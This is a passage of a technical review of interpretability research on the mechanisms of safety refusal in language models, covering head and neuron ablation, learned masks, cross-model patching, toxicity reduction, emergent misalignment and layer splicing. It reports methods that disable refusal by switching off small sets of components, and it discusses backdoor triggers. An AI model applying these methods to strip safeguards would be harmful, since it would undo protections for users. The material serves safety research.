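Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found far larger effects from single heads. They ablated one head at a time and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They assumed that any large movement was probably towards answering, because a safety-trained model begins nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. To score a head on a whole set of requests, they measured how far its ablation rotated the main directions of variation in the last layer's activations. A greedy search then built groups of heads by repeatedly adding the one with the largest effect. The search took about 6 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 850 for one that generated full replies.

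In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating the highest-scoring head for each request raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 64%. Ablating a fixed group of three heads, which make up about 0.018% of the model's weights, raised it to about 72%. Most of the model's 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when ablated one at a time.

These results depend heavily on the kind of ablation. Zhou and colleagues ablated the heads by forcing them to attend equally to every earlier token. When they instead shrank the heads' outputs almost to zero and repeated the search, the rate of harmful replies rose by no more than 3 percentage points, and the ten highest-scoring heads were almost entirely different. They conclude that the important heads work by picking out harmful content, which a head can't do if it attends equally to everything.

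A head with flattened attention still adds a vector to the residual stream, and if that vector is abnormal, the disturbance itself may account for some of the effect. Shrinking the head's output tests necessity more directly, and it gave little support for a small fixed group of necessary heads.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, selected heads by what they do in an ordinary run. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They looked for "detection heads", which attend more to the harmful word than to its replacement. They also looked for "refusal heads" and "safety neurons", whose outputs point from the activations of helpful replies towards those of refusals. Removing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution, and removing the safety neurons reduced it even more. This agrees with Frank's account that later components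 turn detection into a refusal.

Chu and colleagues also strengthened all three groups instead of removing them. On average across six models, safe replies to adversarial prompts rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.7%. The selected components can strengthen refusal, but some may only affect its wording, because they compared refusals with practical instructions, and a head that only helps phrase an apology would also score highly.

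### Learning which parts to switch off

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to choose the parts. They gave every attention head and neuron a mask value of 1 or 0, where 0 switches it off, and trained all the values together on 100 examples. A jump from 1 to 0 has no useful gradient, so they computed the model's output with values of exactly 1 or 0 but calculated gradients as if the values could change smoothly. They trained two masks at once and penalised overlap between them. One mask was meant to keep only a small circuit that still refuses, and the other to keep most of the model but lose refusal.

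In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the second mask switched off 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons. Harmful replies rose from 0.8% to 96.9% on one benchmark and from 7.9% to 81.5% on another. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 5.5 points.

The first mask kept 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, and the resulting circuit gave no harmful replies. Yu and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient for safety. But a circuit that refused everything, or produced only gibberish, would get the same score. Their experiments on backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, include an example. When they trained the mask with a cruder method, the model collapsed, and both the backdoor's success rate and the model's mathematics score fell to zero.

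The two masks also select different components. Of the model's 1,024 heads, the search switched off about 31 to break refusal but kept only about three to preserve it. At least two-fifths of the neurons in the small circuit were not in the set whose removal broke refusal. In a further search, switching off 0.32% of neurons and no heads raised harmful replies to 96.1%, nearly as much as the original mask did. At least two different sets of components can therefore pass the necessity test.

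The paper gives no results for random masks of the same size. Like distributed alignment search, the training optimises directly for an effect, so it may find weak points that normally play no part in the decision to refuse.

The backdoor experiments test the method on a behaviour that certainly came from fine-tuning. The researchers trained the same model to refuse whenever a certain phrase appeared. Switching off 0.42% of its neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% or less and lowered MMLU by 1.6 points. A narrow behaviour from a short round of fine-tuning can evidently be quite separable. The comparison with ordinary refusal is less clear. When the search included heads as well as neurons, removing the backdoor lowered the mathematics score by 7.4 points, more than removing ordinary refusal did.

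### Control neurons and a search for backups

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate neurons with controls and looked for backups in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Linear classifiers narrowed about a million neurons down to about 2,000 whose activations distinguished refused requests from answered ones. The researchers tested up to 500 of these at a time, replacing each neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and measuring the drop in the total probability of the tokens that begin 17 stock refusals.

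They did the same to 300 control neurons from similar layers. If a candidate's average drop is $D$, and the drops for the controls have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its score is

$$Z = \frac{D - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

For example, if a neuron lowers the probability of refusal by 3 points, and the controls average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, its score is 4. The researchers kept neurons whose scores were significantly high after correcting for the number of tests.

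To find backup neurons, they held these neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the final set. Some of the later neurons may have become important only after the first ones were held constant. Others may have been left out of the first round because it was limited to 500 candidates.

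The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, about 0.01% of each model. Replacing the values of all the neurons in a set reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests like those in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different benchmark. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested. On a third set of harmful requests, the drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. The neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B come close to passing the necessity test on those requests, while Qwen3.5-9B still refuses almost all of them.

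After the intervention on Qwen3.5-9B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell by 30.5 points on the second benchmark, but the share that a judge model counted as refusals fell by only 7.5 points. The model often still declined in different words, as expected when neurons are chosen for their effect on the first token of stock refusals. Counting only phrases such as "I cannot" would have made the effect look about four times as large.

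Li and colleagues also searched for neurons behind refusals of harmful images and found between zero and nine per model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found a single neuron. Replacing it reduced refusals by 40 points on images like those used in the search but had no effect on images from other sources. If they had tested only images like those in the search, they could have reported a single-neuron mechanism for visual refusal.

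### How small are these parts?

The four studies report parts of very different sizes, partly because of how the researchers set up their searches:

| Study | Part removed | Effect of removal | Comparison with other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Phi-4-mini | 10 of 768 heads | Refusals fell from 33 to 8 of 33 | No random group for behaviour |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3 of 1,024 heads | Harmful replies rose to about 72% | Every head ablated singly |
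| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Harmful replies rose from 0.8% to 96.9% | No random mask |
| Li and colleagues, ten models | 48–130 neurons | Refusals fell by 9–33 points | 300 control neurons tested singly |

Zhou and colleagues usually stopped their search at five heads or fewer, and Yu and colleagues chose how heavily to penalise large circuits. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, searches only the outputs of MLPs, and selects about 5% of the eligible weights. Finding a small part is therefore weak evidence that refusal itself is compact. It may only show that a small intervention in the right place can disrupt a larger mechanism.

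### Side effects that general exams miss

Zhou, Yu, Li and their colleagues all tested selectivity with general measures of knowledge, reasoning or language. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such tests can miss. The "patches" in the title are steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it refuse more. For each of four models, Canesse and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered and wrote 29 related prompts per request: 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused the alarming words.

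One method, CAST, adds the vector only when the activations match a certain pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the share of harmful prompts the model refused from 31.2% to 81.5%, while its MMLU score fell by 0.07 points. But the share of related harmless prompts the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. A simpler method that always adds the vector reduced this share from 98.8% to 28.4% in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights.

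A method called AlphaSteer had the opposite result in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model still answered 95.8% of the related harmless prompts, down from 99.2%, but its MMLU score fell by more than 10 points, so both tests are needed.

Canesse and colleagues added refusal instead of removing it, so their figures don't apply directly to the circuit studies. But those studies could use the same approach. After removing a supposed refusal part, researchers could test whether the model still answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, corrects false assumptions in questions, and warns about a medicine's side effects. A part responsible for all these behaviours would not be specific to refusing harmful requests, but removing it might barely change the model's score on a multiple-choice exam.

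### Heads that may predate safety training

Comparing prompts within one model can show which components take part in refusal, but not whether safety training gave them that role. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing all the attention weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat with those of its base model. The hybrid remained almost as safe as the chat model. The most important heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat also overlapped considerably with those in Vicuna-7B, another chat model made from the same base.

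This fits the adjusted-machinery hypothesis. The base model's heads may already have been able to detect harmful content, and later training may have mainly changed how the MLPs and other components respond to it. But training may instead have changed both the attention weights and the other weights, with either set of changes enough to produce refusal. Restoring only the base model's attention weights would then have little effect. Putting the trained attention weights into the base model would help distinguish these two explanations.

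## Swapping single heads and neurons between base and fine-tuned models

In cross-model patching, researchers test what safety training added by running a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copying activations from one (the donor) into the other (the receiver). Because the prompt is the same, every difference between the runs comes from training, and researchers don't need carefully matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Patching into the base model tests whether the fine-tuned model's activations are sufficient for the safety-trained behavior, and patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary.

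### Why the two models' activations are comparable

The order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Suppose neuron 1 in one network responds to mentions of explosives and neuron 2 to mentions of food. Another network, trained from scratch, might learn the same two neurons in the opposite order and work just as well. Copying neuron 1's value from the first network into neuron 1 of the second would turn a signal about explosives into one about food.

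Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so each neuron normally keeps its role. Some methods, such as LoRA, restrict the changes further by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2025) compared the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream before and after DPO. In all four models, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

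However, an activation also reflects the donor model's earlier computations. Suppose training changed only layer 5, and a head in layer 20, which training left unchanged, takes input affected by that change. The head's output will differ between the two models, and copying it into the base model may transfer the new behaviour. Cross-model patching therefore shows where a difference passes through the network, which may be many layers after where training created it.

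### One circuit before and after arithmetic training

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used cross-model patching to study a side effect of fine-tuning. Training Llama-7B on arithmetic had also made it better at keeping track of objects. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

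They used path patching to find a circuit for this task in Llama-7B, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%. This left 72 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. The heads form four groups:

- Five "structure readers" gather information about the part of the sentence they are in.
- Twenty "position detectors" work out where in the list the requested box appears.
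- Seven "position transmitters" carry that position to the end of the prompt.
- Forty "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy its name to the output.

Prakash and colleagues identified these roles by patching heads between prompts with different boxes and objects. When the original prompt asked about the first box and the other prompt asked about the third, patching the position heads made the model name the third object in the original prompt's list. The circuit evidently passes along the box's place in the list instead of its letter or contents.

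They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing all other heads with their average outputs but leaving the MLPs running. They also searched for a new circuit in Goat-7B, one of the arithmetic-trained models, and found one with 175 heads. The table gives each circuit's accuracy in each model:

| Model | Further training | Full model | 72-head circuit | Faithfulness of the 72 heads | 175-head circuit |
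|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 | 79% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The original circuit therefore remained after all three kinds of training and still accounted for most of the models' performance.

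A separate search in FLoat-7B also found a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues conclude that arithmetic training added components to the circuit, and describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. The match is loose, since only 54 of the original 72 heads appear in the corresponding groups of Goat's circuit, and five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters. The circuit sizes also depend partly on how many heads the researchers started with, because path patching ranks heads without giving a cutoff. They started with 90 in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic-trained model, then removed the least useful ones.

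The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt that the extra heads were new. In the original Llama-7B, Goat's 175 heads reached 77% accuracy on their own, 11 points more than the full model. This gain is about two-thirds of the improvement from arithmetic training, without any change to the weights. Apparently, the extra heads could already help with the task, and some heads outside the circuit lowered accuracy.

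### Where the improvement passes through

For the cross-model patches, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B and a model fine-tuned on arithmetic the same prompt, then copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. The position transmitters' outputs also produced a large improvement. This is a clear success on the sufficiency test and shows that Llama's later layers can use activations from the fine-tuned models.

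The improvement from copying the value fetchers' output into Llama is weaker evidence that the value fetchers themselves improved, because that output contains the object's name and so gives Llama most of the answer. Better position information from earlier heads would also improve the output, much as the last neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example depends on an earlier head. The improvement from patching the position transmitters suggests that at least some of the change happened before the value fetchers.

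Both the original Llama-7B and the arithmetic-trained Goat-7B needed the position detectors. Ablating them lowered accuracy on the box task from 66% to 4% in Llama and from 82% to 6% in Goat. But ablation removes everything the group does, including what it could do before training. To test whether the trained change was necessary, the researchers would have to copy Llama's activations into Goat. They measured only the box task, so the experiment does not test selectivity. Goat and FLoat had similar circuits even though only Goat's training used LoRA, which is some evidence that the circuit is stable across training methods.

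These results favour the adjusted-machinery hypothesis for a skill the base model already had. Many base models also already refuse some harmful requests, but safety data would train a model to respond in a new way to a class of prompts, which the arithmetic data did not do for Llama.

### Patching neurons throughout a reply

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025) applies cross-model patching to safety training. The researchers fine-tuned base models on ordinary conversations (SFT), then used DPO to train them to prefer harmless replies. This gave them three checkpoints of each model: base, SFT and safety-trained.

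To choose neurons, they had the SFT and safety-trained models read the same replies, which the SFT model had written. If $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ are neuron $i$'s activations in the two models at token $t$, its change score over $N$ tokens is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(a_i(t)-a'_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

For example, a neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 at one token and 0.1 at another has a score of about 0.22. The researchers called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons "safety neurons". These make up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B.

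A refusal is many tokens long, so they repeated the patch at every token:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the receiver on the same text, overwrite those neurons with the stored values, and let it choose the next token.
3. Add that token to the text and start again with both models.

The donor therefore processes the text the receiver generates. If the receiver begins with "Sure, here", the safety-trained donor computes a continuation from that opening, and its activations may still turn the reply towards a refusal.

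A separate model scored how harmful each reply was. As with the recovery score for an ordinary patch, the researchers measured how much of the difference between the receiver and the donor the patch closed, so 100% would mean that the patched receiver was as safe as the donor. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that patching about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance. A third-party summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives a more varied set of results, in percent:

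| Receiver | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 56 | 65 | 63 | 78 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 101 | 101 | 76 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 71 | 63 | 134 | 103 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 90 | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Gemma-7B, SFT | 96 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 83 | 81 | 68 | 83 |

Only six of these 24 figures reach 90%, and the average of all 24 is about 82%. That is still a large effect, much larger than that of patching the same number of random neurons. The rows for the base models matter most because those models had not been through SFT either. In Llama-2-7B, the patch closed 56% to 78% of the gap in safety, so the neurons come fairly close to passing the sufficiency test.

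But the receiver needed the entire safety-trained donor to run beside it and supply 20,000 new values for every token. These values depend on everything the donor has computed in earlier layers, including its attention to the prompt, so the receiver did not gain a part it could use by itself.

### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

A comparison with helpfulness training suggests that the safety neurons are not selective, although general ability barely changed in these experiments. The researchers used DPO to train other copies of the models to give more helpful replies, then ranked the neurons in the same way. The safety and helpfulness rankings had a correlation above 0.95, and about 15,000 neurons were near the top of both.

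They then patched these shared neurons between the two kinds of model. Activations from the helpfulness-trained model made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe, and the reverse patch had the opposite effect. The same neurons can therefore push a reply in either direction, depending on their activations. Deleting them to remove safety training would probably damage helpfulness too.

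The vectors these neurons add to the residual stream have no obvious connection to safety. The output tokens they make more likely fall into groups such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets.

The results look better on stability. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, and the resulting neuron sets overlapped by more than 95%. However, all five runs used the same starting model, data and training method. A different training method could well produce a different set, and the method they chose strongly influenced where they could find anything.

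### What the tuning method decided in advance

The researchers fine-tuned the models with (IA)³, a method that multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the original weights frozen. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 and its factor is 1.1, the neuron passes on 2.2. They applied (IA)³ only to the MLPs, so every effect of safety training on these models began with rescaled MLP activations.

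Because the attention weights could not change, copying the activations of every MLP neuron would reproduce the safety-trained model's behaviour, however refusal normally works. The experiment therefore could not have shown that safety training acts mainly through attention. The finding that 5% of MLP neurons account for most of the effect is still informative, because it shows how concentrated the effect is among them.

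Even this concentration may depend partly on (IA)³, because it multiplies activations. Multiplying by 1.1 changes an activation of 10 by 1, but an activation of 0.1 by only 0.01. Ranking neurons by the size of the change therefore favours those that were already very active. This might help explain why safety and helpfulness training produced such similar rankings. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since training on reasoning preferences produced rankings much less similar to either.

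The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper also covers Qwen2.5-3B, but it does not seem to settle this objection. According to the third-party summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the researchers tested only one training method, (IA)³ with DPO, and neurons might not keep their functions if training changed all the weights.

Evidence from models with ordinary safety training is mixed. Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat with the base model's, and the hybrid stayed safe, which is consistent with safety training having changed the MLPs. But *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different, weight-based method and located safety neurons mostly in the attention layers. Patching MLP neurons from Llama-2-7B-Chat into its base model would be a useful next step, since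 Meta's training could change both kinds of layer.

### A few toxic neurons, or half the network?

Preference training can also teach a model to avoid toxic language. Yang and colleagues re-examined an explanation of this by Lee and colleagues (2024), based on GPT-2 Medium. According to Lee and colleagues, a few MLP neurons promote toxic words, and DPO leaves these neurons almost unchanged but slightly changes earlier layers so that the model avoids activating them. If so, the trained behaviour would be very compact.

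To test it, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, which gave them a "toxic direction" in the residual stream. They then selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with this direction, about 0.06% of the MLP neurons in Mistral-7B. In each original model, they set these neurons to their average values after DPO and generated continuations of 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. A classifier gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1:

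| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four large groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The neurons contribute to the effect but are not sufficient to reproduce it, even in GPT-2 Medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed the explanation.

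To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction had fallen. If the neuron's activation is $m$, its output vector is $v$, and $w$ is the toxic direction scaled to length 1, the reduction is

$$\Delta = (m_{\text{before}}\,v_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}\,v_{\text{after}})\cdot w.$$

A neuron can reduce toxicity in several ways. If its vector points towards toxicity and its activation falls from 2 to 1.5, it adds less toxicity. If its vector points away from toxicity and its activation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, it counteracts toxicity more strongly. Activations can also be negative, which reverses a neuron's contribution. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether the vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive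 or negative before DPO.

The neuron groups that Lee and colleagues had not considered were important for reducing toxicity. In Mistral-7B, patching only the neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.502. Also patching the neurons with anti-toxic vectors and negative activations lowered it to 0.307, and patching all four groups lowered it to 0.138.

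But the four groups together contain between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons. Most of the others moved in the opposite direction, towards toxicity. The patch left those changes out, which may explain why it reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, it produced about 85% and 94% of DPO's effect.

These results favour the diffuse-change hypothesis, since more than half of the neurons can hardly count as a separable part. But they do not show that training needs to change so many neurons. Yang and colleagues included every neuron that moved in the right direction, however slightly, and a much smaller selection might have worked nearly as well. The 20,000 safety neurons came from a search that kept only the largest changes, so the sizes of the two sets are not directly comparable.

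The patch also had side effects. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score fell from 0.225 to 0.207 after the four-group patch but only to 0.221 after DPO. The patch used the same average values for every prompt and token, which may have removed some of the neurons' ordinary responses to the text.

Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without a trained donor, by shifting the original model's activations according to whether each neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity. One setting matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, though it lowered the Wikipedia score more than DPO did. The original models therefore already had neurons that could produce less toxic text, and only the activations of those neurons had to change.

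### Heads that carry emergent misalignment

Researchers have also used cross-model patching to study training that makes a model less safe. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used LoRA to make three such models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Their "base" was this Instruct model, which had already been post-trained.

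They calculated the average difference between each model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Then they copied one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the Instruct model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved in that direction. This let them rank all 368 heads in the earlier layers without scoring generated text for each one.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Even if each list were five random heads from layers 17 to 22, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.01. But all three models came from the same Instruct model, and the researchers ranked the heads in each using the same set of answers. The heads may be important routes to layer 23 for many kinds of fine-tuning.

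To test necessity, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's own top five heads with those of the Instruct model throughout the reply. They generated 16 answers to each of nine test prompts and had another model judge which answers were coherent and misaligned:

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
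| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The finance and sports results are strong evidence that a few heads account for much of the change. The medical result is much less clear. There, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Some misalignment remained in every model, so the five heads only partly pass the necessity test. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact percentages could change a good deal with a different set.

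The opposite patch, which inserted all five fine-tuned heads into the Instruct model, was less complete. It moved the model's activation towards the misalignment direction by about 22% of the full difference for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. These figures cover only the activation at the end of the prompt. To test whether the heads are enough to cause misaligned behaviour, the researchers would also have to generate answers from the patched Instruct model and check them for misalignment.

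Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads separately by copying their outputs between the misaligned models. They used fixed answers and measured how much more probable the misaligned answer was than the aligned answer under each model. In the finance model, this preference was 0.013 normally and −0.107 with the Instruct model's three heads. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, so those heads restored a little over half of what the finance model's own heads contributed. Across all six combinations of donor and receiver, the average recovery ranged from 59% to 119%. The heads evidently carry similar information in the three models, but this experiment does not show that the heads alone can change what a model writes.

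The evidence on selectivity is encouraging but limited. Coherence did not fall, and the number of correct answers to 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a model trained on harmless medical advice also barely changed that model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers. These experiments did not test whether the heads affect other behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty or following instructions.

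### A repair with 17 heads

In an informal experiment on a similar model, a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a researcher looked for a set of activations that could undo bad medical advice. The researcher tested attention heads and blocks of MLP neurons, kept those that made safe answers more likely, and rejected any that hurt performance too much on a set of science questions. The final set contained 17 attention heads between layers 12 and 19.

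The Instruct model gave safe answers to 30 of 36 new medical questions, and the fine-tuned model to three. Copying the 17 heads' activations from the Instruct model into the fine-tuned model raised its safe answers to 27. The method also worked on a Llama model, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, although the researcher had to adjust the search.

Putting three examples of safe answers before each question raised the Qwen model's safe answers from 3 to 23, nearly as many as the patch produced, without any access to the model's activations. The patch was better at preventing bad advice, with one unsafe answer compared with nine for the prompt. Still, the prompt's success suggests that the model must have kept most of its ability to give safe advice, which makes the success of a 17-head patch weaker evidence that the bad advice comes from those heads.

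Across the components the researcher considered, those whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to affect the answers less when patched, though the correlation was slight. Copying the activity of the 17 heads from the Instruct model into the misaligned model repaired most answers, but the researcher did not test the same heads in the other direction. Adding a single direction from the misaligned model to the Instruct model lowered the number of safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size also lowered it, to 12. It is therefore unclear whether the 17 heads could cause bad advice in a model that did not already give it.

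## Swapping whole layers and stored prompts between base and fine-tuned models

Before swapping 17 heads or 20,000 neurons, a researcher has to choose them, and a poor choice can hide a part that exists or suggest one that doesn't. Researchers have avoided this problem by replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, or all the keys and values a model has stored for its prompt. These swaps can't isolate a small part, but they can show at which layer and which tokens a trained behaviour enters the computation.

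### Splicing two models together

Sharma and Trivedi ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after layer $l$ with the base model's. They did this at every token position, including each new token of the reply. The later layers compute everything, including their keys and values, from the residual stream they receive. The swap is therefore equivalent to running the base model's first $l$ layers followed by the fine-tuned model's remaining layers:

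$$\big(T^{\text{ft}}_{L} \circ \dots \circ T^{\text{ft}}_{l+1}\big) \circ \big(T^{\text{base}}_{l} \circ \dots \circ T^{\text{base}}_{1}\big)(x).$$

Here $T_i$ is layer $i$, $L$ is the number of layers and $x$ is the text. Dumas and colleagues made a similar hybrid by replacing layers of Gemma 2 a few at a time.

If $l = 0$, the hybrid is the fine-tuned model. If $l = L$, only the output layer still comes from the fine-tuned model, so it would be unsurprising if the hybrid behaved like the base model. Intermediate values of $l$ are more informative because many fine-tuned layers still run after the swap and could in principle restore the trained behaviour.

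### How deep refusal runs

Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of models on 100 harmful requests. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, an attempt to comply, or degenerate text such as gibberish or a repeated prompt. Refusals became less common as more of the layers came from the base model:

| Fine-tuned model | Depth at which refusal fell halfway to the base level | Refusal with the deepest swaps |
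|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% | Almost zero |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 35% | About half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | The base model's own high rate |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | About half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88% | About half the original rate |

In the Llama and Mistral models, more than two-thirds of the fine-tuned layers were still running at the halfway point. These layers evidently rely on something the earlier layers supply. In Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a few late fine-tuned layers were enough to keep most of the refusals.

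These depths are approximate. In Tülu, which has 32 layers, 88% corresponds to layer 28, but other experiments in the same paper put the change at layer 21 or 22. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the estimates range from layer 17 to layer 24. A halfway point is harder to locate when the base model already refuses often, and base Qwen2.5-7B refused 40% of harmful requests in one of the paper's tests.

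Inserting activations from another model could also stop refusals simply by disturbing the computation. Sharma and Trivedi checked this with several controls, each applied at about the layer where refusal changed. The figures are percentages of all replies that were refusals:

| Activations used in the fine-tuned model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 97 | 93 | 100 |
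| The base model's, same prompt | 28 | 56 | 61 |
| Its own plus random noise as large as the difference | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| Its own plus the difference, randomly rotated | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| The base model's, unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least 95% of the replies behind the zeros in the last row were degenerate, so those zeros don't mean that the models complied. Noise and rotated differences had almost no effect, so the size of the change cannot explain the loss of refusal. When Sharma and Trivedi added the average difference between the two models' activations as one fixed vector, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still refused 94% of requests. The reversal therefore depends on how the base model represents the particular prompt.

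The paper describes the reverted text as fluent, which is mostly true but not for Llama-2-7B-Chat. At layer 10, 38% of that model's replies were degenerate and 34% complied. Some of the degenerate replies may reflect how the base model handles a prompt in chat format, since noise of the same size produced almost no degenerate text.

Sharma and Trivedi also replaced short runs of consecutive layers in fine-tuned models with layers from the base models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing up to four layers left refusal at 94% or higher, wherever those layers were. Replacing eight layers lowered refusal to about a third for some runs in the early and middle part of the network. Replacing eight layers never lowered refusal below 88% in Qwen2.5-7B or 72% in Tülu. This is evidence against refusal depending on only one or two layers, unless other layers can take over their role.

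The experiment cannot test selectivity, because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. As the swaps went deeper, correct answers to general questions in TruthfulQA and HellaSwag also fell by almost half. Behaviours changed in a different order in different models, so alignment as a whole did not disappear at any single depth.

### Removing a behaviour and installing it

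Sharma and Trivedi stress that reversing a behaviour at layer $l$ does not show that the behaviour is located in the first $l$ layers. Suppose fine-tuning changed two layers of a 32-layer model. Layer 5 now writes a signal into the residual stream when a request is harmful, and layer 20 now converts that signal into a refusal. Replacing the fine-tuned model's first five layers with the base model's removes the signal, so the model stops refusing. But putting the fine-tuned model's first five layers into the base model doesn't make it refuse, because the base model's layer 20 doesn't use the signal. The base model would need the first 20 fine-tuned layers to refuse.

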